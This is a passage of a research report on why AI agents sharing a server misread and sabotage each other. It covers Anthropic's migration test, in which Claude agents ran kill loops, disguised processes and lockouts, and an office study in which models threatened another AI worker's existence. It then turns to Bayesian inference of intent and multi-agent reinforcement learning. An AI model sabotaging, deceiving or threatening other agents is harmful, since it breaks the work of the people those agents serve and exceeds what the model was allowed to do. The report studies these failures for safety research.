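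This method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the method implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A message about a rival could likewise do more than change one of an agent's beliefs, for instance by reminding it that its neighbours may be colleagues.

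### A test, or a contest

The models may also have realised that researchers were testing them, or they may have been imitating hacking contests they had read about. Several unknown users with administrator rights on one server, each pushing the others out, look a lot like a contest in which teams fight for control of a machine. Kill loops and disguised processes are normal tactics in such contests, and a model that has read about them might use them too. Anthropic does not report checking for either possibility.

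This doubt changes the answer more than the others do. If all three copies thought they were in a contest, each really was trying to beat the other two, and they correctly saw each other as hostile. Their mistake would have been about the situation.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The mathematics agents at Anthropic also killed each other's processes, and nobody was testing them, so agents can sabotage each other outside a test. The Mythos Preview agent that worried about harming "real colleagues" also doesn't sound as if it thought it was in a contest, though that is only one fragment.

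A study by the research group Compassion in Machine Learning offers some evidence on whether recognising a test affects how a model behaves. It placed a model in a fictional office where another AI worker, Atlas, politely refused to do a small piece of work the model needed. The researchers rated the pressure the model applied on a nine-point scale, with threats to Atlas's existence at the top. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only model with fully visible reasoning, showed signs of recognising a test in 10 of 30 conversations as Atlas's manager and in 4 of 30 as a peer, but its pressure stayed near the top of the scale in both roles. Its aggression therefore didn't closely follow how often it openly suspected a test. Still, it tended to make threats in the conversations where it recognised a test, and the researchers can't rule out that this recognition encouraged the threats. The evidence is weak because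 it comes from one model, in a setting without a server.

### Only Claude models, with high privileges

Every agent in the migration test was a Claude model, so the results may not generalize to agents from other developers. In the office study, the four non-Anthropic models made existential threats in 89 of 120 conversations in which they acted as peers, compared with 1 of 60 for the two Anthropic models. Aggression toward other AI systems can evidently differ greatly between developers.

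The study doesn't help further here. Atlas refused openly, so there was no hidden motive to misread. Atlas was also usually a Claude model, so Anthropic's models were dealing with a model from their own family while the others were not, which could explain part of the gap. Restraint in the office didn't carry over to the server either, since Sonnet 4.6, one of the two restrained models, was among the worst offenders in the migration test.

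*ClashBench* found that agents from other developers also interfere with running tasks, often more than Claude does. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of deliberate interference at 31.6 percent and Qwen3.8-Max the highest at 70.2 percent, both running in Claude Code. These rates don't show whether the agents also assume that others are obstructing them on purpose.

The privileges are harder to dismiss, because the *ClashBench* agents also had them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder kind of clash. Two agents work on the same code for different people, and the researchers then combine their edits. In one group of tasks, both agents had to change the same code in ways that conflicted but that a careful programmer could reconcile. A single Opus 4.8 agent that knew both requirements satisfied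 them in 62 percent of cases. Two Opus 4.8 agents unaware of each other did so in 16 percent, and when they failed, the combined code typically met only one requirement. The agents produced broken software but did not fight each other. However, their edits met only when the researchers combined them, so neither agent saw any interference it could misread. The study therefore doesn't show that agents with fewer privileges are less suspicious. High privileges probably have more effect on what an agent does once it thinks another is hostile than on whether it thinks so.

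### Separating misreading from rivalry

To find out whether agents fight because they misjudge each other or because their goals conflict, researchers would need to independently vary whether the agents' goals are compatible and whether the agents are told about each other and each other's assignments. The two explanations predict different results across these conditions.

| Goals | Agents informed? | Sabotage if misreading drives it | Sabotage if rivalry drives it |
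|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | No | Common | Rare |
| Compatible | Yes | Rare | Rare |
| Incompatible | No | Common | Common |
| Incompatible | Yes | Rare | Common |

The first and last rows are the informative ones. Anthropic's test started in the third, where both explanations predict a fight.

The agents with compatible goals would still have to interfere with each other's work. For example, one might be speeding up database queries while another adds logging, with both rewriting a configuration file that could hold all of their settings. If they interfered with each other less often than the agents with incompatible goals, they might stay peaceful only because nothing had disrupted their work. The informed agents would also need to learn what the others had been asked to do, since knowing only that someone else is on the server could just as easily make them more suspicious.

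Mediratta and colleagues come closest to this design. They compare contradictory tasks with complementary ones, in which the agents must agree on a shared interface, and vary whether each agent knows about the other. But both requirements can be met together in all their tasks, so none is equivalent to a server with room for only one language. They also measure whether the code works, whereas this experiment would need to record sabotage and beliefs.

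Researchers would have to elicit those beliefs before the first retaliation, while a belief that the other agent is hostile can still be false. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers a partial precedent. Its agents choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, and the game stops at the first attack, so all the private reasoning the paper records comes before any retaliation. On a server, asking an agent whether someone is obstructing it might plant the idea. Researchers could instead copy each agent when it first notices interference and question only the copy, while the original carries on without hearing the question. The copy would estimate the probability that the interference came from a fault, a timer, a peer with its own task, a peer trying to obstruct it, or an intruder, and would also say whether it thought it was in a test.

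The researchers could then compare the copies' answers with what the originals did next. If the copies of uninformed agents with compatible goals mostly suspected obstruction, and the originals with the most suspicious copies were the ones that attacked, misreading would be the more likely cause of the attacks. If the copies of informed agents with incompatible goals correctly said that a neighbour had conflicting orders, and the originals locked it out anyway, a better understanding of the neighbour would not have prevented the conflict.

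## How does an agent infer intent from interference, and where does the inference fail?

An agent that finds its files restored can see what happened but has to infer why. Bayes' rule is a way to work back from an event to its likely causes, and psychologists have used it to model how people infer goals from actions. Language models may not compute anything like it, but the rule still specifies what any agent would need to know to interpret interference correctly, and therefore where the interpretation can go wrong.

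### Working backwards from actions

Applied to goals, Bayes' rule takes this form, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before anyone saw the actions. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable those actions would be for someone with that goal. Multiplying the two for each candidate goal, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions.

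The likelihood is hard to obtain because it requires knowing what someone with a given goal would do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) derives it from the assumption that agents pursue their goals more or less efficiently. The model works out how an agent would plan for each candidate goal and compares these plans with what the agent did. A detour makes a goal less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model allows for some randomness in how agents act.

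To test this, the researchers showed 16 people a dot moving through a maze. They described the dot as an alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C, and paused the animation to ask how likely each place was. While the dot's path was about equally short for A and B, people rated the two about equally likely. Once the dot moved one step past the wall in the middle, they clearly favored one. The best version of the model correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, even after a check for overfitting.

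In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall anyway, people thought B was less likely to be its goal, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. An agent on a server could reason the same way about what its neighbour did not do. If someone with administrator rights could have copied the customer database or deleted the backups, but only restored two configuration files, they skipped the shortest route to most things an intruder would want.

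In a second experiment, people watched the alien's whole path and then judged which place it was heading for at an earlier point. A model in which goals can change correlated with their answers at 0.95, compared with 0.57 for a model with a single fixed goal. In a conflict over a server, an agent that unknowingly overwrites another agent's file and later retaliates has acquired a new goal. An observer that assumes goals are fixed will conclude from the retaliation that the agent was hostile from the start.

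The mazes were much easier to interpret than a server, because Baker and colleagues told people that the dot was an intelligent creature, marked its possible goals with letters and showed the entire maze. They call the problem ill-posed without such help, since solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what others might be thinking. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends inverse planning to goals that concern other agents, such as helping or hindering another agent in getting up a hill. An agent that suspects obstruction also has to judge whether another agent is helping or hindering it.

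### Types, and beliefs about beliefs

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals. An agent that restores Friday's files, for example, may have mistaken the edits for a malfunction. Game theorists therefore combine a player's private goals and information into its "type". *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) used types to avoid an infinite regress of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs.

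The regress arises when two agents on a server don't know each other's orders. The Rust agent's best action depends on what it thinks the Go agent wants and what it thinks the Go agent believes about the Rust agent. A Go agent that takes the Rust agent for an intruder may lock it out, whatever the Go agent's own orders are. The Go agent's behaviour depends in turn on what it thinks the Rust agent believes about the Go agent, and so on. Harsanyi calls these first-order, second-order and third-order expectations.

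Harsanyi imagines a lottery that assigns each player a type before the game begins. Everyone knows the odds, but each player sees only its own type. Because a type includes the player's beliefs about the others, nobody has to work through the endless regress of beliefs about beliefs, and a single probability distribution describes the whole game.

This solution requires all players to know the odds. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) notes that the requirement was controversial at the time, citing a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten. Two agents that meet by accident would struggle to satisfy it, because nobody has told them how often peers and intruders turn up on such a server.

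*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) starts instead from what a single agent believes. It builds on a standard model of planning, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and updates these probabilities after each observation. An ordinary POMDP does not model other agents, so their actions look like random noise in the environment.

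One example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point, and the player hears a growl from the correct side 85 percent of the time. Opening either door puts the tiger behind a random door again. If another player may have opened a door between two growls from the left, those growls are weaker evidence that the tiger is on the left than they would be for a lone player. A player that treats the other as noise also can't learn the other's habits, however long they play.

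In an interactive POMDP, an agent is uncertain about another agent as well as the environment, and it can model that agent in two ways. A subintentional model treats the other agent as a simple mechanism, such as one that takes each action with a fixed probability. An intentional model treats it as acting rationally on its beliefs and preferences. On a server, a timer would fit a subintentional model, whereas a peer and an intruder would both need intentional ones. The first agent can't observe the other's beliefs or preferences, and has to infer even the other's actions from their effects on the environment.

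The regress returns with intentional models, because the other agent may have beliefs about the first. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a finite level, because beliefs nested without limit are not computable in general and each level requires much more computation. A level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise, a level-1 agent can model others as level-0 agents, and so on. An agent that considers ten models at each of three levels must solve about a thousand planning problems. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation by tracking a random sample of possible beliefs at each level, though the number of possible plans remains a problem. In game theory, *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) generalises Harsanyi's types to include players whose reasoning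 stops at some depth.

Shallow reasoning is a poor explanation for hostile readings, though an agent that stops reasoning early may fail to predict an opponent that reasons further. A peer unaware of anyone else on the server is a level-0 agent, the simplest intentional model available. Modeling a reasoning opponent that wants to stop a particular rival takes one more level, because that opponent has beliefs about its rival. The agents in the migration test quickly assumed deliberate obstruction, so if their reasoning resembled this scheme at all, they skipped the simpler explanation for a more elaborate one. Depth matters more once the fight has begun, because an agent has to consider how its rival interpreted its kill script to see that a lockout might be a response to it.

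### Three reverts

Suppose the agent on the sales-report server edits a configuration file and later finds the old contents in it. It considers three explanations: a fault, an intruder, or a peer with conflicting orders. A fault here means any cause that doesn't involve another agent, such as a timer or a failed save. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of one revert |
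|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Intruder | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Peer with conflicting orders | 0.08 | 0.6 |

The agent repeats its edit twice, and each time the old contents come back. If the three reverts are independent, the products of prior and likelihood are

fault: 0.90 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0001

intruder: 0.02 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.0043

peer: 0.08 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.0173

Dividing each by their sum, about 0.0217, gives the posterior. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation for an agent that never considers the peer hypothesis, with the other two priors scaled up to add to 1.

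| Reverts | Fault | Intruder | Peer | Intruder, with no peer considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 43% | 11% | 46% | 21% |
| 2 | 6% | 19% | 75% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 20% | 80% | 97% |

Each revert is twelve times as probable if either kind of agent is at work as it is if the fault is the cause, so three reverts are good evidence that some agent is responsible, but not of its purpose. The peer was four times as probable as the intruder before the first revert, and it stays that way however many reverts follow, because both explanations make each revert equally probable.

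### When the evidence fits both a peer and an intruder

In the example, the probability of an intruder rises tenfold, from 2 to 20 percent, because a fault has become less likely. The probability of a peer also rises tenfold, so an intruder is no more likely relative to a peer than before. The agent could easily mistake the rise for mounting evidence of an attack.

To tell a peer from an intruder, the agent needs evidence that one is more likely to produce than the other. Suppose a peer would leave a commit note explaining its change half the time, and an intruder would do so 5 percent of the time. Finding a note after the third revert multiplies the odds in favour of a peer by ten, from 4:1 to 40:1, and the probability of an intruder falls to about 2 percent. Finding no note raises that probability to about 32 percent. A direct message about the other agent's orders would work in the same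 way. But either kind of evidence becomes useless if intruders learn to fake it so well that they are as likely as peers to produce it.

The example also assumes equal likelihoods. An intruder might have little interest in restoring an old configuration file. If it did so with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6, three reverts alone would leave the probability of an intruder below 1 percent. However, an intruder posing as a peer will try to act like one, so an agent can't count on this difference.

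It follows from the arithmetic that identical evidence can't separate two explanations, but how much the quality of evidence matters to AI systems in practice is an empirical question. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) offers some data, although it is a benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure in a multi-agent system, not why. In one system, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, attribution was 53 percent accurate for agents that processed data and 22 percent for agents that worked with the web, probably because a crashed script leaves a clear trace while search results are often ambiguous. Failures early in a run were especially hard to attribute, which is discouraging because the first few minutes of a turf war hold the best evidence of how it began.

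It is less certain whether agents mistake ambiguous evidence for proof of hostility. In the migration test, agents that initially didn't know about one another quickly settled on a hostile explanation, which is consistent with this mistake. But Anthropic doesn't report how confident they were. An agent might act against an intruder it considers only 20 percent likely because it thinks waiting would be too risky. Acting for that reason wouldn't show that it had misjudged the evidence.

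### The explanation the agent never considered

An agent that doesn't consider the peer as a possible cause ends up 97 percent sure that an intruder made the three reverts. Its calculation is correct. It reaches that figure because the fault explains three reverts poorly and an intruder is the only other explanation it considers. Further reverts will make it more certain.

The agent also won't notice from its predictions that it has left out an explanation. Albrecht and colleagues apply a theorem by the economists Kalai and Lehrer to their own setting. Roughly, if a player gives some probability to everything that can actually happen, its predictions of what others will do next come arbitrarily close to the truth. An agent that has never thought of a peer can meet this condition, because the intruder it imagines would produce the same reverts. After the third revert, it puts the chance of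 another at 59 percent. An agent that has considered all three explanations puts it at 60 percent, so both predict well, but only the second has a reasonable view of who is responsible.

A list of types can fail in other ways that are easier to detect. According to *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019), the usual method works well if the types are "sufficiently representative" of how others really behave. The paper deals with types that are right in kind but wrong in detail. For example, an agent might correctly guess that it is dealing with a peer but expect the peer to check the files every hour when it checks every ten minutes. The paper's method estimates such details for each type as observations come in. Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test that an agent can run during an interaction to see whether a hypothesised type fits the behaviour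 it observes. Such a test could reveal the mistake if an agent expects data theft and never sees any, but not if the intruder it imagines would behave exactly as the real peer does.

The best evidence that language models fail to consider another agent as the cause of interference comes from the migration test, but it isn't conclusive. Anthropic reports that some agents in that test stopped interpreting the interference as hostile once they had told each other their goals. These messages might have introduced an explanation the agents had never considered. But they were also strong evidence of a peer, so they would have persuaded an agent that had already considered a peer but thought it unlikely. The mathematics agents that blamed a guardrail for killing their processes may also have failed to consider other agents, because they weren't supposed to have any neighbours.

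A model can also know of a possibility without thinking of it at the right moment. Anthropic concludes from its experiments that all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives, but are not disposed to act on this unprompted. If the same applies to interference, an agent asked whether two agents might receive incompatible orders would say yes, but still not think of it when its own process stops unexpectedly. Researchers could test this by giving some agents a list of possible explanations, including interference by a peer agent, without indicating which is true. If those agents inferred hostility less often than the others, agents probably don't consider a peer on their own, though the list might also make them think a peer more likely.

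Experiments that supply the possible answers can't reveal this failure. In *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), for example, language models played a word game in which each player was either a spy or a citizen, so the truth was always among the options.

### Starting out too suspicious

An agent may consider all three explanations and still begin with the wrong priors. If the agent in the example started with the intruder and peer priors reversed, at 8 percent for the intruder and 2 percent for the peer, it would put the probability of an intruder at 80 percent after three reverts.

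Repeated reverts can correct an agent's bad prior about whether there is a fault, but not its prior about whether a peer or an intruder is more likely. An agent that begins 99 percent sure of a fault, and divides the last percent between peer and intruder in the original proportion, still arrives at about 5 percent for a fault after three reverts. The ratio between peer and intruder stays the same after every revert. If a bad prior leads the agent to attack a peer, the peer's retaliation will even seem to confirm that prior.

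Albrecht and colleagues ran a large set of simulations with an older kind of AI system, programs that explicitly maintain probabilities over types. They found that such a program's priors can significantly affect its long-term payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the program plans.

It is a conjecture that language models start out too suspicious, possibly because people write much more about break-ins than about two maintenance scripts that undid each other's work. A model trained on their writing may therefore have read about far more attacks than harmless collisions. Anderson reports that Claude models became less belligerent when Anthropic dropped its training against adversarial agents, which is consistent with the conjecture. But that training may have changed how the models respond to rivals without changing how many enemies they expect.

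Another of Anthropic's experiments counts against a general tilt toward suspicion. An agent that had not been warned about unreliable sources had to make decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Some models kept relying on that scout even though its reports contradicted the others. A model that generally expected hostility should have done better. If language models do have skewed priors, the skew must depend on the situation. They would be too trusting of what others tell them and too suspicious of whoever silently changes their files.

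The correct prior also varies with the environment. A server that anyone on the internet can reach will have more intruders than one behind a company's firewall, and peers will cause a larger share of reverts as the company deploys more agents. Whether an agent is too suspicious therefore depends on how often each cause is behind a revert on machines like its own.

### Counting one event as three

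The example multiplied 0.05 by itself for the three reverts, which treats them as independent. But if the fault is a maintenance timer that restores the file every ten minutes, the second and third reverts are almost certain after the first. The probability of all three, given a fault, is then about 0.05, which is 400 times the original figure. If a peer or an intruder would also use a script, the probability of three reverts is about 0.6 for each of them.

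Three reverts from one mechanism therefore provide no more evidence than one. The agent's probabilities should stay where they were after the first revert, at 43 percent for the fault, 46 percent for the peer and 11 percent for the intruder. An agent that treats the reverts as independent will instead almost rule out the fault. The error is worse if the agent has also overlooked the peer, because it will be 97 percent sure of an intruder when even its incomplete list of explanations justifies only 21 percent.

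An agent can correct for this by estimating how probable each revert was given the ones before it. The model that Albrecht and colleagues use allows this because each type specifies how likely every action is after any history, so one type could be a repeating timer. They also show that the common practice of multiplying the probabilities of individual actions leads to correct beliefs only under certain conditions. They analyse alternatives for cases where players change type during the game or where one player's type is correlated with another's.

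Agents that are copies of one model are likely to have correlated types, so they may act alike without coordinating. Anthropic ran a writing workshop in which agents received no guidance on what to write about, and several of them, across several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". An observer who assumed that their choices were statistically independent would suspect coordination. Similarly, if three copies react to the same overload by locking their files within the same minute, a fourth agent may mistake this for a coordinated attack.

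Anthropic's experiments provide good evidence that copies of a model act alike. They did not test whether an agent would misread this similarity as coordination, or whether agents count repeated reverts as separate pieces of evidence, so both ideas are conjecture. What agents tell each other also calls for caution, because if three copies of one model agree that an intruder is on the server, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to three.

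## What happens when a learning agent treats other agents as part of its environment, or as enemies?

The agent on the sales-report server considered several explanations for a revert. Many learning programs never do this, because their designers decide in advance whether the program treats other agents as part of its environment or as enemies. Either assumption can lead to conflict, and neither requires the program to reason about the other agent's goals.

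In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. The basic theory assumes that nothing else in the environment is learning. Littman (1994) called this view "solipsistic" in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* and proposed the Markov game as a wider framework.

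In a Markov game, the world is in some state s. Players 1 and 2 choose actions a₁ and a₂ at the same time. Each player i then receives a reward rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), so both the rewards and the transitions depend on what everyone does. Share-or-guard is the special case with only one state. On a real server, the state would include the files, the running processes and the free memory, and one agent's action could limit what another can do an hour later. (Littman later learned that mathematicians had proved results about this model in 1953 under the name of stochastic games, as he recalls in ML Retrospectives' *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*.)

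### Other agents as part of the environment

An independent learner ignores the other players' actions and learns only how its own actions tend to turn out. From player 1's point of view, the transition function is then

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over all of player 2's possible actions, and π₂(a₂ | s) is the probability that player 2 takes action a₂ in state s. Player 1's rewards average over player 2's actions in the same way. The rules of the environment, T, may never change. But if player 2 is learning too, π₂ changes, and T₁ changes with it. This is non-stationarity, the change in an environment's behaviour, as one learner sees it, that comes from other agents changing theirs.

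In the share-or-guard game, for example, if the other agent shares 90 percent of the time, sharing earns 3.6 on average and guarding earns 2.9. If the other agent later shares only half the time, sharing earns 2 and guarding earns 2.5. To an independent learner, it looks as if sharing has stopped working. Two learners that start by acting at random each share half the time, so their early experience favours guarding.

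Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each attempt, it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, γ sets how much future rewards count, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) raises two objections to giving each of several agents its own copy of this rule. The estimate wrongly treats an action's value as independent of what the other agents do, and taking the maximum no longer makes sense when those agents help determine the result.

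Such a learner can start guarding against a peaceful neighbour after a brief fault. Suppose it ignores future rewards (γ = 0), has α = 0.1, and has learned from long experience with a sharing neighbour that sharing is worth 4 and guarding 3. A faulty timer then locks the neighbour's files for three rounds, so sharing earns the learner nothing. Its estimate for sharing falls to 3.6, then 3.24, then 2.92, which is below 3, so it starts to guard. Because the neighbour is still sharing, guarding earns 3 and the estimate for guarding stays the same. The learner will keep shutting its neighbour out until it happens to try sharing again. It does this without any belief about the neighbour, including whether it is hostile. If the neighbour learns by the same rule, three rounds of earning nothing will make it guard too, and what the pair does next depends on timing and on how often each experiments.

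Independent learning remains popular because it is simple and often works well enough. Shoham and colleagues describe a trading competition for software agents in which the entrants mostly predicted future prices as if they were external events and did not model one another's beliefs. That probably does little harm in a market where each trader has a small effect on prices, but it is riskier on a server with three agents. Mathematical guarantees are also harder to get. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents independent learning rules that are guaranteed to converge in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but describes progress on such rules as limited. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) classifies a wide range of algorithms by how they cope with non-stationarity.

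### How an agent without enemies learns to attack

Leibo and colleagues showed in 2017 that independent learners can become aggressive even when aggression earns no reward. They called their games sequential social dilemmas because players face the incentives of a social dilemma but have to learn courses of action instead of choosing once between cooperating and defecting.

In one of these games, Gathering, two players move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. Neither player gains or loses points for a hit. Each player was a small neural network that received an image of part of the grid, with itself in blue and its opponent in red. Nothing in the program represented the opponent's goals, and each player treated the other as part of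 the environment.

The researchers trained pairs of players for 40 million steps in many versions of the game, varying how fast apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after two hits. Players fired more often when apples were scarce or when two hits removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training. When further training changed how often players fired, they almost always fired more.

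Players learn to attack because a player that removes its rival can collect every apple alone for a while, and the learning rule counts those later apples as reward for firing the beam. Consistent with this, players that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more readily, except when apples grew back so fast that one player couldn't collect them all.

Leibo and colleagues then matched players from peaceful versions of the game against players from violent ones to see what each style earned. Most of the settings that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, where players are motivated both by greed for all the apples and by fear of being the only one that never fires. Two aggressive players remove each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does.

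These players attacked without misreading anyone, since firing at the rival benefited them. Gathering differs in this way from share-or-guard, where fear is the only motive for guarding. Even if the players had known their opponent better, they would often still have had a reason to shoot. This is consistent with *ClashBench*, where some agents killed running tasks without any sign of thinking that those tasks were hostile.

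In Gathering, larger networks attacked more. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hitting a moving rival, a skill that small networks struggle to learn, whereas collecting apples is easy. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Hunting together is the harder skill there, and larger networks did more of it. Cooperation may also be the harder skill on a server, because an agent can kill a process with one command, whereas reaching an agreement with an unknown neighbour takes many steps. That would fit the higher truce rates of the newer Claude models, though not their early lockouts.

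Later work has changed both the game and the players. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a version in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so players who harvest too much harm everyone. Results from that version are evidence about overuse of a shared resource and may not apply to attacks on a rival.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) kept the beam but replaced the neural networks with programs written by language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python program to control a player, ten players ran it together, and the model then revised it over three rounds. Some models received only the average reward after each round. Others also received scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, but were still instructed to maximise reward. Gallego reports that programs written from reward alone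 contained elaborate combat routines that wasted actions, while those written with the social scores divided the territory and never fired.

The rewards differed little between conditions. On the efficiency measure, Gemini's programs averaged 4.58 with reward alone and 4.59 with the social scores, while Claude's averaged 3.47 and 3.53. The combat routines therefore can't have lowered rewards much on average, which may explain why a model given only rewards didn't delete them. Each condition had only three independent runs, and the evidence about combat comes from Gallego's reading of the code. The apple supply stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test whether scarcity makes language models write more aggressive programs.

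### Assuming an enemy

Littman's 1994 paper did include the other player in the calculation, but as an opponent with exactly opposite interests. His algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps a separate estimate Q(s, a, o) for each combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

where the sum runs over the learner's own actions. The learner looks for the mix of actions π with the best result against whatever the opponent could do to hurt it most. This gives it a guarantee, because if its estimates are right, no opponent can push its average reward below V(s).

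Littman tested the guarantee in a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two players with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, each for a million steps. One player of each kind trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other trained against another learner of the same design. He then froze all four and trained a new challenger to beat each one. The table shows the share of games each frozen player won.

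| Method | Training partner | Against random moves | Against a hand-written program | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random moves | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Same design | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random moves | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Same design | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

A perfect minimax player would have broken even against its challenger. The two minimax-Q players did worse but still won over a third of their games, while the Q-learning players won none. Ordinary Q-learning always makes the same move in the same position, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. So it is reasonable to assume an enemy when a determined attacker can study the agent and adapt to it.

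Littman acknowledged that a zero-sum game leaves no room for cooperation. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, extended the method to games in which interests may coincide. The algorithm comes in two versions, which Shoham and colleagues describe separately. Foe-Q uses the minimax value. Friend-Q uses the largest payoff available under any combination of actions, as if the other player would always do its part:

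V₁(s) = max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

Someone outside the algorithm has to choose which version to use, and so label the other player a "friend" or "foe". The learner never infers this label from the other player's behaviour.

In the share-or-guard game, Foe-Q compares the worst result of each action. Sharing can earn as little as 0, while guarding earns at least 2. Choosing between them at random doesn't help, because an agent that shares with probability p when the other agent guards earns 2(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is zero. Foe-Q therefore guards, which guarantees it 2. Friend-Q looks for the highest possible payoff, which is 4 when both agents share, so it shares and estimates its payoff as 4.

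| Labels | What the two agents do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Each treats the other as a friend | Both share | 4, 4 |
| The first treats the second as a friend, the second treats the first as a foe | The first shares, the second guards | 0, 3 |
| Each treats the other as a foe | Both guard | 2, 2 |

Two agents that treat each other as foes each get half of what they could have had, even though their interests hardly conflict. An agent that treats another as a foe when the other shares gets 3. Because this is more than its guaranteed 2, the agent has no obvious sign that it could have gotten 4.

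Foe-Q learns only about payoffs from experience. After enough exploration, its table will correctly show that sharing with a sharer earns 4. But it never uses a count of how often the other player shares, so a thousand peaceful rounds won't change its choice. A commit note could have overcome the bad prior of the agent in the earlier calculation, but it would have no effect on Foe-Q.

Shoham and colleagues point out that the proofs for these methods cover only special kinds of game. Friend-Q needs a combination of actions that is best for every player at once. Foe-Q needs a saddle point, an equilibrium where no player loses if another departs from it. The estimates have to meet these conditions throughout learning, which is hard to check in advance. The payoffs of share-or-guard meet both conditions, one at each of its two equilibria, so we can't tell from them which label is right.

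A related algorithm, Nash-Q, avoids the label by using the payoff of an equilibrium instead. But share-or-guard has one equilibrium worth 4 and another worth 2, and Shoham and colleagues object that players in such games need outside help to settle on the same one. Minimax-Q is also hard to use on a server. It requires an agent to observe its opponent's actions, according to the supplementary materials for *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, but an agent on a server often sees only the effects of those actions.

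### Learning what the other agent does

Opponent modelling replaces the fixed label with an estimate of how the other player behaves. In the simplest version, which Shoham and colleagues trace to a procedure called fictitious play, the learner assumes that the other player will take each action as often as it has in the past. It then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff,

max over a₁ of Σ P(a₂) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

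where P(a₂) is the frequency of action a₂ so far. If the other agent has shared in seven of ten rounds, sharing is worth 2.8 and guarding 2.7, so the learner shares. If it has shared in six, sharing is worth 2.4 and guarding 2.6, so the learner guards. Unlike Foe-Q, it can change its mind about a peaceful neighbour.

The frequencies don't show why the other player acted or how the learner's own behaviour contributed. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, note that an agent using this kind of best response assumes that its own behaviour has no effect on its opponent. If the other agent guards only because the learner does, the learner will count a long run of guarding, conclude that the other agent always guards, and keep guarding. To discover its mistake, it would have to share at least once, which lowers its payoff by 2 if the other agent guards that round.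 If sharing leads the other agent to share too, the learner gains 2 in every later round. Even with a 10 percent chance of that, the trial breaks even on average after ten more rounds, but a learner that relies only on the frequencies will never try it.

This is an example of a wider weakness. Crandall and Goodrich (2011) found in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* that most leading algorithms of the time performed poorly in some important repeated games because they failed to make profitable compromises. To compromise, an agent has to accept some risk, which conflicts with keeping its losses small.

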